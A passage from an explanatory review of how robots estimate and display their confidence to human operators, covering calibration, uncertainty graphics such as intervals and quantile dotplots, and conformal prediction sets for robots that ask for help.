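Calibration and discrimination can change separately. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) studies a robot that estimates its chance of success by checking whether the assumptions behind its programs still hold, such as whether its camera is working. In a simulated navigation task, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 9.2 percentage points. Two standard recalibration methods cut the gap to 0.7 and 1.3 points, but the AUC barely changed, from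 0.916 to 0.911 and 0.918. Both methods adjust the probabilities without reversing the order of any two cases, so they cannot help an operator who needs to know which case is riskier.

New information can improve how well an estimator separates successes from failures. When Cao and colleagues gave the original estimator more training data, its AUC rose to 0.985 in navigation. For a physical arm arranging blocks, it rose from 0.774 to 0.886, although the calibration gap stayed large at 17.1 points. They also trained a second program to predict whether the estimator's verdict of success or failure was correct. Its inputs included how much of the task the robot had finished and how closely the situation resembled past examples. For the arm, this program reached an AUC of 0.948 with a calibration gap of only 2.6 points. The 0.948 is not directly comparable with the 0.774, because it measures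 how well the program separates right verdicts from wrong ones, not successes from failures.

Even discrimination is only a rough guide to whether a report will help. The table below compares four possible reports for the kerb robot. Each report groups kerbs together and gives the true average failure rate for each group, so all four are calibrated.

| Report | Kerbs grouped together | AUC | Average points lost per crossing |
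|---|---|---|---|
| 13% everywhere | All four | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3.5% or 22.5% | 2% with 5%; 15% with 30% | 0.71 | 6.75 |
| 2%, 10% or 30% | 5% with 15% | 0.73 | 8 |
| Exact rate | None | 0.76 | 6.75 |

The three-value report discriminates better than the two-value report but leads to worse decisions, because it combines a kerb where the operator should let the robot proceed with one where they should take over. The two-value report combines only kerbs that call for the same action, so it leads to decisions as good as those made from the exact rates. A designer who knows the operator's costs can therefore check whether a report separates the cases on either side of the operator's threshold, which is more specific than measuring how well it separates cases in general. The exact report scores only 0.76 because chance still decides what happens at each kerb.

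### Confidence alongside other information

Displays rarely show a grade or percentage alone. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014, divides the information a display might give an operator about an automated system into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's goals, current state and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it accounted for. Level 3 covers projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty. The levels follow psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive their surroundings, understand them and project what will happen next.

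Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a computer recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Its first choice was wrong in three out of eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as intelligence reports. Each participant used three versions of the display, which showed level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three levels. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose as the display included more levels, but workload and response time did not increase.

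The experiment is good evidence that operators can use a fuller display without slowing down. It is weaker evidence that showing a probability of success helps, because the third level added projections and uncertainty together, on top of the explanations. At the kerb, this would mean showing the planned route, then the reason for choosing it, and then the expected result and its likelihood together. If decisions improved at the last step, the operator might have benefited from learning what could go wrong or how likely it was.

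SPIRIT, a recent robot system, links the confidence on the display to the robot's share of control. Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, built it for a robot arm that hangs from a cable and does maintenance work such as closing industrial valves. The operator moves a second arm by hand and feels forces through it, while a headset shows camera pictures and a three-dimensional model of the scene. A neural network estimates where the valve is and how uncertain that estimate is. The command to the robot is

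α × (operator's command) + (1 − α) × (robot's command).

When the uncertainty is below a fixed limit, α is one half and the robot helps guide the operator's hand. Above the limit, α becomes 1 and the operator has full control. The headset shows both α and the confidence, and the operator can change the balance with a foot pedal.

Fifteen people tried to grasp a valve remotely. All of them succeeded with SPIRIT, taking an average of 62 seconds. With the same headset and force feedback but no help from the robot, 14 succeeded, averaging 149 seconds. With a plain video screen and no force feedback, 13 succeeded, averaging 160 seconds. When the researchers disturbed the robot's perception, everyone still succeeded with SPIRIT, but only six succeeded with a version that kept guiding them towards a false position.

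These results support handing control back when perception becomes unreliable. They do not show how much displaying confidence helped, because SPIRIT switched off the faulty guidance whether or not the operator looked at the number. Participants rated the headset display 6.75 out of 8 for helping them understand the robot's confidence and authority, but this rating does not measure whether they made better decisions. The displayed confidence is about the valve's position, not the chance of grasping it. Lee and colleagues set the uncertainty limit from the highest uncertainty seen in normal operation. A limit based on the consequences for the operator could be higher or lower, depending on how much harm a misplaced pull would do.

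A robot arm can also signal uncertainty through its movement. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) showed 55 people animations in which an arm approached an object directly, looked around on the way, hesitated or backed off abruptly. For every animation, the most common answer was the intended label, chosen by as many as 47 people for "confident" and as few as 29 for "curious". The participants did not have to decide whether to intervene, so it is unclear whether recognising hesitation would help an operator know when to take over.

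### When the simulator is wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the simulated kerb behaves like the real one. Suppose the simulator does not model ice and gives a 5 per cent chance of failure at a kerb where ice has raised the true chance to 30 per cent. The operator lets the robot proceed and loses 30 points on average, when taking over would have lost only 10. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong. The operator is unlikely to notice the error from the report alone, because participants in the grid game readily followed even random grades.

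Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind a self-assessment come largely from the robot's own version of the task. This is one reason they use five separate scores. An outcome assessment is credible only if the scores for the world model and the planning program are also good. In one of their examples, the index is −1 because the planning program stopped before finding a workable plan. The forecast of failure is correct, but an operator who saw only the index could conclude that the road was impassable, when more computing time might fix the problem.

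A robot can look for signs of a faulty model while it works. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024), a robot compared its measured position each second with the positions its simulator had predicted. The result was a number near 1 when the measurement was typical of the predictions and near 0 when it was very surprising. In simulated trials, the number averaged 0.88 when the simulator included a patch of ground that disturbed the robot's movement, 0.16 when it left the patch out, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked the way. If the number fell below a chosen limit, the robot ran ten new simulations and updated its reported confidence.

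The comparison took 0.003 seconds, while each new assessment took about 46 seconds, a good reason not to reassess constantly. A higher limit triggered more assessments and kept the reported confidence closer to that of a robot that reassessed at every step. However, the researchers treated that robot's confidence as correct, even though it relied on the same simulator. The result shows that occasional reassessment can approximate constant reassessment, but it doesn't show whether either predicts how often the robot will actually succeed.

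The new simulations also depended on new information. In the trials that tested reassessment, the robot could sense both the difficult ground and the wall, and it added them to its simulator as it met them. A delivery robot whose wheels start to slip might detect that its predictions were wrong without identifying ice as the cause. If its simulator still doesn't include ice, ten more runs will give about the same 5 per cent. A warning that the robot's predictions no longer match events would then be more useful to the operator than a new percentage, provided it came before the robot was halfway up the kerb.

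Comparing reports with real outcomes is a more direct test, and Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score for it. But outcomes are recorded only when the operator lets the robot cross, mostly at kerbs the robot rated as safe. These outcomes can reveal overconfidence, as on the ice. But a robot that is too pessimistic about snow could keep giving the same warning indefinitely unless someone lets it try a few snowy kerbs where a failure would do little harm.

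## Which words, numbers and graphs of uncertainty people read correctly

An operator whose robot reports "good confidence" has to work out how high that confidence is. The same forecast could appear as a percentage, an interval, a bundle of possible paths, a set of dots or an animation, and people misread each format in particular ways. Most of the evidence comes from people reading forecasts of wind, storms or bus arrivals, or graphs of chemical measurements, rather than supervising robots.

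### Probability words

A word such as "likely" covers a range of probabilities, and some organisations publish the ranges they intend. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three such scales. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for 66 to 100 per cent and "very likely" for 90 to 100 per cent. The European Food Safety Authority uses "likely" for 66 to 90 per cent, and NATO uses it for 60 to 90 per cent.

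The delivery robot succeeds at its four kinds of kerb 98, 95, 85 and 70 per cent of the time. On the IPCC scale, "success is likely" is true at all four, so it doesn't help the operator tell them apart, and neither does "most likely outcome: success". "Very likely" means at least 90 per cent, so it is true only at the two safer kinds. That limit happens to match the operator's threshold of a 10 per cent chance of failure, so the phrase is useful, but only if the operator reads it as the IPCC does.

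The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues studied the numbers that people attach to the IPCC's terms. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, these numbers agreed poorly with the IPCC's own table, and giving people the table improved the agreement only slightly. People's answers differed so much that the terms overlapped, and some answers reversed the terms' order. People also gave numbers that were too low for terms that meant a high probability and too high for terms that meant a low one. An operator who took "very unlikely to fail" to mean 15 per cent would take over at the safest kerb and lose 10 points instead of an average of 2.

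The meaning of a probability word may vary more between people than within one person's use. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes people who each use a word consistently but disagree with one another, so that "likely" means at least 50 per cent to one reader and at least 75 per cent to another. The review adds that some studies dispute this consistency, because context changes how people interpret a word. *Verbal probabilities* identifies the severity of the consequences as one such influence. "Unlikely to fail" might therefore suggest one number when the robot is carrying a parcel across an empty yard and another when a child is nearby.

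Robot grades such as "good" and "fair" probably leave even more room for disagreement, since they combine the chance of failure with how bad that failure would be. EFSA reports that the research on probability words unanimously criticises using them alone. People often choose words because they reasonably want to avoid sounding more precise than they are, but a vague word doesn't show how imprecise the forecast is. A number or range printed beside the word would.

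### Percentages and natural frequencies

People can compare a percentage directly with a threshold. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested a choice much like the one at the kerb, in which people with a virtual budget decided whether to pay for salting roads before a possible frost. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) reports that people made better decisions when the forecast included a probability, better even than people who were told which choice was best. Kay and colleagues suggest that advice which is right on average will sometimes look wrong afterwards, and that people stop following it after a few such cases. An operator might likewise stop trusting a display that showed only "take over".

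Percentages are harder to understand when the reader has to combine several of them. Suppose the robot fails at 13 per cent of kerb crossings, and a warning light comes on before 80 per cent of failures and 20 per cent of successes. When the light is on, the chance of failure is 37 per cent, though a reader could easily take it to be 80 per cent. *Natural frequencies* replace the percentages with counts of cases. Out of 1,000 crossings, 130 fail, and the light comes on before 104 of them. The other 870 succeed, and the light comes on before 174 of those. The light therefore comes on before 278 crossings, of which 104 fail.

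Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that people without special training were more likely to solve problems that involve combining probabilities when the text gave counts. They later found that counts also helped medical experts with one such problem, judging what a positive test result meant. If the robot's software has already done the arithmetic, "37 per cent" and "37 times out of 100" give the operator the same answer, so counts help less. They would be most useful where an operator has to combine a warning with background knowledge, such as how often the robot fails on wet days.

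### Error bars and intervals

Suppose the delivery robot has to stop before a kerb 60 centimetres ahead. After braking, it rolls 50 centimetres on average. The distances are normally distributed (they form a bell curve), with a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 10 centimetres. The robot then overruns the kerb in 15.9 per cent of stops.

A *prediction interval* shows where the next stop is likely to end. A 95 per cent prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average, here from about 30 to 70 centimetres. A *confidence interval* shows how precisely the company knows the average. It is calculated from the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of test stops. After 100 test stops the standard error is 1 centimetre, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 52 centimetres.

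Both intervals look like the same kind of bar on a screen. *Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) points out that a large enough sample can make a confidence interval as short as anyone likes. After 10,000 test stops, the confidence interval would be less than half a centimetre long, but the robot would overrun the kerb just as often. An operator who took it for the range of likely stops would see almost 10 centimetres of clear space before the kerb. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman showed that bars for the precision of an average can mislead readers of scientific results about how much difference a treatment makes. An operator who has to judge the next stop needs the prediction interval.

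People can misread error bars even when the bars are correctly labelled. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015), 96 people saw bars that covered 95 per cent of the measurements of two chemicals in seawater, with text explaining this. The researchers asked them how often there was more of one chemical than the other. For one pair the answer was about 75 per cent, but most people guessed around 20 or 25 per cent. Sarah Belia and colleagues found in 2005 that researchers also misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars.

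People also attach too much importance to the ends of an interval. Some treat every value inside it as equally likely, or assume that probability drops sharply just outside it. *Decisions in the Balance* (Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments in which people used wind forecasts to decide whether to shut off an electrical circuit that might start a wildfire. One experiment compared 15 kinds of graph and five kinds of text. Decisions depended mainly on how wide the display of uncertainty looked and whether any part of it crossed the critical wind speed. These features still affected decisions when people could choose or combine graphs.

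The table applies the same shortcut to the robot, with the rule "take over if the bar reaches the kerb".

| Interval | Range | Does it reach the kerb at 60 cm? |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for the average, after 100 test stops | 48–52 cm | No |
| 50% for the next stop | 43–57 cm | No |
| 80% for the next stop | 37–63 cm | Yes |
| 95% for the next stop | 30–70 cm | Yes |

All four bars describe the same robot, but the operator's decision depends on which one the designer chose. If an overrun is as bad as any other failure, the shortcut is correct with the 80 per cent interval. Ten per cent of stops fall beyond that interval's upper end, so the bar reaches the kerb exactly when the chance of an overrun reaches the operator's threshold. The same bar would be too long or too short for an operator who weighs the failures differently.

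### Forecast cones and bundles of paths

American hurricane forecasts often show a storm's expected track inside a cone that covers the places its centre may go and widens with time. Ian Ruginski, Lace Padilla and colleagues compared versions of the cone with an *ensemble*, a bundle of separate possible tracks, and found that people judged the same storm differently depending on the graph. Viewers of the cone could take its growing width to mean that the storm was growing. An ensemble gave people a better idea of how probability was spread across the map, but when they judged the danger at one place, they could give too much weight to a single track that passed through it.

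Operators could misread the uncertainty in a robot's planned path in two ways, depending on how it is drawn. They might think a widening band means that the robot will swing from side to side, when it only means that the robot's later positions are harder to predict. If the display shows a bundle of possible paths instead, one line through a parked bicycle could alarm them even if 99 other lines missed it.

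The number of lines affects what an ensemble can show. In *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics*, Petek, Nabergoj and Štrumbelj (2025) work this out for outcomes drawn at random. If a graph shows n of them, the probability that the next outcome falls between the lowest and the highest is at least

(n − 1) / (n + 1).

The new outcome is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and only the top and bottom places lie outside the range. So nine lines cover 80 per cent of outcomes, 19 cover 90 per cent, 39 cover 95 per cent and 199 cover 99 per cent. For paths, this coverage applies at each point separately, not to the whole path.

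A bundle of predicted paths that stays clear of an obstacle is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each path has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a bicycle, all the paths in a bundle of 19 will miss it about 38 per cent of the time.

### Quantile dotplots

A *quantile dotplot* draws a forecast as a small number of equally likely dots. Kay and colleagues developed it for bus arrival times on phone screens. A 20-dot plot of the robot's stopping distance divides the distribution into 20 slices of 5 per cent each, with a dot at the middle of each slice. The lowest dot is at the distance that 2.5 per cent of stops fall short of, the next at the distance for 7.5 per cent, and so on up to 97.5 per cent. For this robot, the three lowest dots are at 30.4, 35.6 and 38.5 centimetres and the three highest at 61.5, 64.4 and 69.6. The plot below stacks the dots in columns 5 centimetres wide and is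 turned on its side.

| Stopping distance | Dots | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–35 cm | ● | Stops in time |
| 35–40 cm | ●● | Stops in time |
| 40–45 cm | ●●● | Stops in time |
| 45–50 cm | ●●●● | Stops in time |
| 50–55 cm | ●●●● | Stops in time |
| 55–60 cm | ●●● | Stops in time |
| 60–65 cm | ●● | Overruns the kerb |
| 65–70 cm | ● | Overruns the kerb |

Three of the 20 dots lie past the kerb, so the operator can estimate a 15 per cent chance of an overrun, close to the exact figure of 15.9 per cent. Operators with different thresholds can use the same picture. One with a threshold of 10 per cent can take over when at least three dots are past the kerb, and one with a threshold of 20 per cent can wait for at least five.

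Kay and colleagues space the dots evenly because randomly sampled dots would change each time the graph was drawn. Twenty random stops by this robot would include exactly three overruns only about a quarter of the time.

In a test of the design, 541 people read forecasts based on real bus data from Seattle. Each person saw forecasts drawn as a smooth density curve, 20 dots, 100 dots and 50 thin stripes, and used a slider to answer questions such as "what is the chance that the bus arrives within ten minutes?" When the true probability was 50 per cent, the standard deviation of their answers was about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the curve or 100 dots, and 16 with the stripes. Using 20 dots instead of the curve gave a small but real improvement.

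Kay and colleagues think the number of dots matters because people can tell how many objects they see, up to about four, without counting. With 100 dots, counting takes too long, so people probably judge the area instead, as they would with a curve. People were also more confident with 20 dots, the only graph for which more confident answers tended to be more accurate, though the link was weak. But they preferred the look of the curve, rating it 66 out of 100, compared with 43 for the 20 dots.

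*Croissant Charts* (Fygenson, Bertini and Padilla, 2026) found a much larger advantage for dots over curves on a different task. It asked 808 people which of two chemicals was more likely to be at or below a given concentration in seawater. Each question showed a pair of distributions, one above the other, in the same kind of graph. In half of the groups, both graphs had the same height, which saves space but means that equal areas no longer stand for equal probabilities. In those groups, the odds of a correct answer were four to ten times as high with 20 dots as with curves for three of the four pairs.

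An earlier pilot with 601 people suggests why. Dotplot readers mostly reported counting dots, which works at any scale. Readers of curves compared heights, areas, widths or slopes, and several of those methods fail when the graphs are rescaled.

For the last pair, whose standard deviations were 4.5 and 5, the dotplots did worst of all, with odds of a correct answer little more than a third of those with curves. A difference this small can be invisible in a plot of twenty dots. If the robot's stopping distances had a standard deviation of 9 centimetres instead of 10, its chance of an overrun would fall from 15.9 to 13.3 per cent, but three dots would still lie past the kerb. This would mislead someone choosing the safer of two robots, but it would not affect an operator whose threshold for taking over is a 10 per cent chance of an overrun, because that operator should take over in both cases.

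Croissant charts, which the researchers designed, divide a smooth curve into vertical slices of equal probability, with a dot in each. Charts with 20 slices did better than equal-height curves on all four pairs, but worse than the dotplots on the three easier pairs.

Twenty dots also cannot show rare failures. A dot appears past the kerb only when the chance of an overrun exceeds 2.5 per cent, so a risk of 2 per cent looks the same as no risk. This is harmless for the operator at the kerb, since both are far below 10 per cent. It would matter if the robot might hit a person, because the operator might then want to step in at a risk of one in a thousand. A display for that robot needs to give the risk as a number or show the rare outcomes in a separate enlarged view.

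### Hypothetical outcome plots

A *hypothetical outcome plot* is an animation in which each frame shows one possible outcome drawn at random from the forecast, so more likely outcomes appear more often. For the braking robot, one frame might show it stopping at 47 centimetres, the next at 58 and the next at 63, past the kerb.

Hullman, Resnick and Adar compared such animations with error bars and with violin plots, whose width at each value shows how common that value is. Each of the 288 participants used only one format. The animation changed frame every 0.4 seconds. The table gives the average error in percentage points for some of the questions.

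| Question | True answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often is A above a mark? | 5% or 95% | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| How often is A above a mark? | 12% or 88% | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| How often is B greater than A? | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| How often is B greater than A? | 96% | 9 | 45 | 54 |
| How often is B greater than A, when they rise and fall together? | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
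| How often is B the greatest of three? | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

Animation had a very large advantage for questions about more than one quantity. With animation, a viewer only has to notice how often B is above A, whereas separate bars require a calculation most people cannot do by eye. Separate bars also don't show whether A and B rise and fall together. For a single quantity, no format was consistently best. Animation was worse for estimating the average of widely spread values, because the line jumped around so much.

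An operator's question may well involve two quantities, such as whether the robot will clear the crossing before a cyclist arrives. A designer who knows this in advance can subtract the robot's clearing time from the cyclist's arrival time and draw the robot's lead as a single dotplot. Hullman and colleagues excluded graphs tailored to the question because they wanted to compare formats that could serve many questions, but a display for one recurring decision can use a tailored graph.

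In the table's top row, where the true answer was 5 or 95 per cent, the average error was 14 percentage points even with animation. An operator who overestimated a 5 per cent risk of failure by that much would put it at 19 per cent and take over unnecessarily.

Part of the difficulty is that an operator can watch many frames without seeing a rare outcome. If each frame has a probability p of showing a failure, the probability of seeing none in n frames is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the kerb where the robot fails 15 per cent of the time, ten frames take 4 seconds and show no failure about one time in five (0.85¹⁰ = 0.197). At the kerb with a 2 per cent failure rate, a failure appears once every 50 frames on average, or every 20 seconds, but 36 per cent of 50-frame viewings contain none. The operator would have to watch 149 frames, or about a minute, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

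A short animation can still improve a decision. If the operator watches ten frames at each of the four kinds of kerb and takes over after seeing any failure, the average loss is 8.0 points per crossing. Always taking over loses 10 points on average, and an operator who knows the exact failure rates loses 6.75.

Hullman and colleagues expected animation to work well for very rare and very common outcomes, because people notice exceptions. They call their evidence for this unclear, partly because their discussion gives the true answer to one question as 76 per cent, while their table gives 96. With the table's figure, the two smallest errors are at extreme probabilities, but the large error at 5 per cent still counts against the idea. A designer could avoid much of the sampling problem by choosing frames the way dots are chosen for a dotplot, so that a 15 per cent chance of failure appears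 as exactly three failures in every 20 frames, though an operator who looked away early might still miss them.

Showing the frames side by side would let the operator see several at once. Zhao and Berger (2025), in *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions*, compared side-by-side and animated displays of coloured maps in which the values in one region varied together from map to map. People noticed the region more often with the maps side by side, but located it more accurately in the animation, where it stayed in the same place on the screen. An operator would need to both notice and locate a patch of ground that several forecasts show as slippery.

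### Showing doubt about the forecast itself

All the formats so far present the forecast as if it were correct. At the snow-covered kerbs, the forecast of 5 per cent is uncertain because it is based on so few attempts. A display could add the range of plausible failure rates, which reaches roughly 25 per cent, but the operator would then have to combine the range with the forecast, and experts disagree about how to do that.

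*More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) describes two views on how to act on several forecasts. One is to average them and act on the result. The other is to give extra weight to the worst case, on the grounds that not knowing a probability is different from facing a known one. At the snowy kerb, an operator who used the average would let the robot proceed, while one guided by the top of the range would take over. This choice has no agreed answer to score people against, unlike an estimate of the chance that a bus arrives within ten minutes.

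In three experiments by Sarma and colleagues, people decided whether to send blankets to farmers in Peru, whose alpacas could die on freezing nights. Some saw a curve for every forecast, and others saw only the outer limits of the set. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people leaned towards the worst case with both displays. When most forecasts clustered together, people tended to discount the one that stood apart. Suppose four forecasting programs give the robot a 5 per cent chance of failure and a fifth gives it 40 per cent. The average is 12 per cent, which favours taking over, but an operator who ignores the outlier will let the robot proceed. That would be a serious error if only the fifth program had detected ice.

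A simpler design adds a label showing how much experts trust the forecast. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) tested such labels on line charts of wind speed, with a band that covered the middle 50 per cent of the forecast. In the first of three experiments, 296 people each decided 36 times whether to shut off an electrical circuit. A correct decision earned 5 cents, shutting off the circuit cost 2 cents, and leaving it on in dangerous wind cost 10 cents. With these payoffs, shutting it off earns more on average when the chance of dangerous wind exceeds 35 per cent.

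The label "low confidence" had opposite effects on either side of that threshold. It made people more likely to shut off the circuit when the forecast gave a 25 per cent chance of dangerous wind, but less likely at 50 and 75 per cent. "High confidence" made little difference compared with no label. The researchers conclude that low confidence made people less certain which action was right given the forecast. Bonuses depended on outcomes that followed the plotted probabilities, so the label moved people away from the better-paying choice on both sides of the threshold. Outside the experiment, it could be sensible to discount a low-confidence forecast somewhat, because a doubtful forecast of 75 per cent may well be too high.

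The effect above the threshold is worrying for a robot display. A designer might add "low confidence" to a 15 per cent failure forecast to make operators more careful. If operators respond as these participants did, more of them will let the robot proceed.

Two further experiments, with 314 and 312 people, tried blur, transparency and traffic-light colours, first as icons below the chart and then on the band itself. Most worked about as well as text, but people associated the colours with danger more than with uncertainty. Blurring the band would have made it look wider and changed the forecast it showed, so the researchers surrounded it with grey fog instead, using darker fog for lower confidence. People rated the fog as a poorer sign of uncertainty than blurred icons. When the forecast risk was low, dark fog also led to more shut-offs than text or transparency did. Adding a third level,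 "medium confidence", had no consistent effect. On this evidence, a short text label beside an unaltered graph seems the safest choice, though it does not show the operator how far to adjust the forecast.

### How far the findings carry over to robot operators

Some of these results recur in different tasks. People counted the dots in displays about both buses and seawater, and the edges and width of a shape affected how they read forecasts of both storms and wind. Many studies have found that people disagree about what probability words mean. These results probably extend to robot displays, because they come from how people see shapes and use language.

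Which graph works best depends on the task. Twenty dots were best for reading one probability and for most comparisons, but worst for comparing two nearly equal distributions. Animation was much better for comparing two quantities, but had no general advantage for reading one. A designer should therefore start with the question the operator has to answer, then look for an experiment that tested a similar one.

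The best evidence on trained operators comes from the professional grid operators in Matzen and colleagues' last experiment. They were more cautious overall than the other participants, but the same visual cues influenced them. If this holds for robot operators, experiments on the public can help designers predict which way a graph will shift operators' decisions, but not how often operators will take over, because that also depends on professional habits and the consequences of a mistake.

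A larger difference between these experiments and robot operation is the time people have to read a display. Hullman and colleagues set no time limit for individual questions, and their participants watched a median of 89 animation frames at a time, or about 36 seconds. The robot arm in PHIL revised its plan every half-second. Most of the people who commented on Kay and colleagues' bus graphs doubted they could use them while walking to a stop, even though they had just read them accurately on a screen. An operator watching several robots is in a similar position. Under that pressure, people may be better at counting three dots than at estimating an area or following a long animation, but none of these experiments tested this.

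Operators also have an advantage over most participants, because they see what happens after many of their decisions. Kay and colleagues argue that people can learn to correct for a graph that always makes risks look slightly too high, but not for one that they read differently each time. By that reasoning, consistency matters more than small average errors in a display that someone uses every day. Two papers examine the separate question of whether more accurate reading leads to better choices. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) uses decisions about catching a bus, and *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) uses a fantasy-sports game.

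Dots, intervals and cones also need a scale, such as distance or time. There is no such scale when the robot is unsure whether the object ahead is a bag, a dog or a child, so a list of the possible objects may serve the operator better.

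## Showing a set of possible answers

*Conformal prediction* is a method for deciding which possible answers a display should list when the robot is unsure, such as when it can't tell what an object ahead of it is. It works with any classifier, a program that sorts things into categories and gives each category a confidence score. The method produces a *prediction set*, a list built to contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with developing the theory over several decades.

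### How the method builds a set

Suppose the robot's company has 99 past cases in which someone checked what the object really was. Each case's score is 1 minus the classifier's confidence in the true answer, so a high score means the classifier did badly. The company sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses one of them as a cut-off. With n past cases and a 90 per cent target, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Here that is the 90th smallest score, because 100 × 0.9 = 90.

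Say the 90th smallest score is 0.80. For a new object, the method calculates the score each answer would have if it were true, and shows every answer whose score is 0.80 or lower.

| Possible answer | Confidence | Score if true | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | 55% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Dog | 25% | 0.75 | Yes |
| Child | 15% | 0.85 | No |
| Box | 5% | 0.95 | No |

The method reaches its target by the same ranking argument that gives the coverage of a bundle of random paths. The true answer's score is equally likely to take any of 100 places among the old scores, and 90 of those places are at or below the cut-off. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 robotics paper, gives the general rule that a new score falls at or below the kth smallest of N old ones with probability k/(N + 1), if there are no ties. The confidences don't have to be calibrated.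 A poor classifier gets high scores on the past cases, which raises the cut-off and makes the lists longer.

The ranking argument assumes that the new case is similar enough to past ones that it could have come anywhere in the sequence. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*. If the company collected its 99 cases in summer, the 90 per cent target may not hold in snow.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average over cases, not to each case. Suppose 80 per cent of objects are easy to recognise and their sets contain the right answer 97.5 per cent of the time, while the sets for the other objects contain it only 60 per cent of the time. The average is 90 per cent, but an operator looking at a hard object has a much less reliable list. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions about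 the data. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to answers from several AI systems, warns that the guarantee does not hold separately for sets with one answer, so a short list is not automatically more trustworthy.

The 90 per cent is also an average over the sets of past cases the company might have collected. With 99 cases, a particular company's actual rate will usually be between 83 and 95 per cent. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that the guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few cases, because its wording is the same for any number of cases.

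A company could apply the 90 per cent requirement separately to easy and hard objects, but it would have to collect more data and show longer lists for the hard ones. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), an experiment on fairness, treats longer lists as a disadvantage for the groups that receive them. A more serious problem for a robot in the table above is that the method counts leaving out "child" as no worse than leaving out "box", although an operator would want to know about a 15 per cent chance of a child.

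### Robots that ask the operator to choose

A robot can use the length of the list to decide when to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. For example, someone might say "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A large language model proposes up to four next steps, and the system adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a confidence, and conformal prediction uses 400 past cases to remove the implausible ones. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks a person.

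For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues scored each past task by the lowest confidence the language model assigned to the correct option at any step, so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which it had been told. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, it completed 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent when it never asked for help. It asked at 58 per cent of steps and in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler rule, which added options until their total confidence passed a limit, succeeded about as often but asked at 72 per cent of steps. In a kitchen task, replacing the language model with a weaker one kept the plans about as accurate but raised the predicted rate of asking from 67 to 86 per cent, which would take more of the operator's time.

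The guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option when it is on the list and stops the robot when it is not. If the sets contain the right option 90 per cent of the time, the robot asks in 60 per cent of cases, and the operator answers a tenth of those wrongly, success could fall to 84 per cent. The guarantee also covers only the choice of step, so a robot that has chosen the right bowl can still drop it.

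Later work has tried to make robots ask fewer or better questions. Ren and colleagues suggested maximising the number of sets with a single option, and *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) does this for classifiers in general, balancing it against average set size. A robot using this method would interrupt people less often, but it would also take more actions that nobody checks. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps KnowNo's way of building sets and fine-tunes the language model for it. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a model that handles images and text checks the robot's possible actions. Its scoring penalises leaving out any suitable option, so that the robot asks about all the plausible choices instead of guessing what the user meant.

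*INSIGHT* (2025) replaces conformal prediction with a program trained to recognise when the robot needs help, based on how the robot's uncertainty changes during a movement. The paper reports that conformal prediction was a useful baseline, but concludes that robots that produce long sequences of actions need methods designed for them.

### Experiments on people given sets

KnowNo's tests assumed that the person answered correctly. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people choose better when shown a set. The researchers assigned each of 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some people had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw conformal sets of varying length.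 The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the correct answer about equally often.

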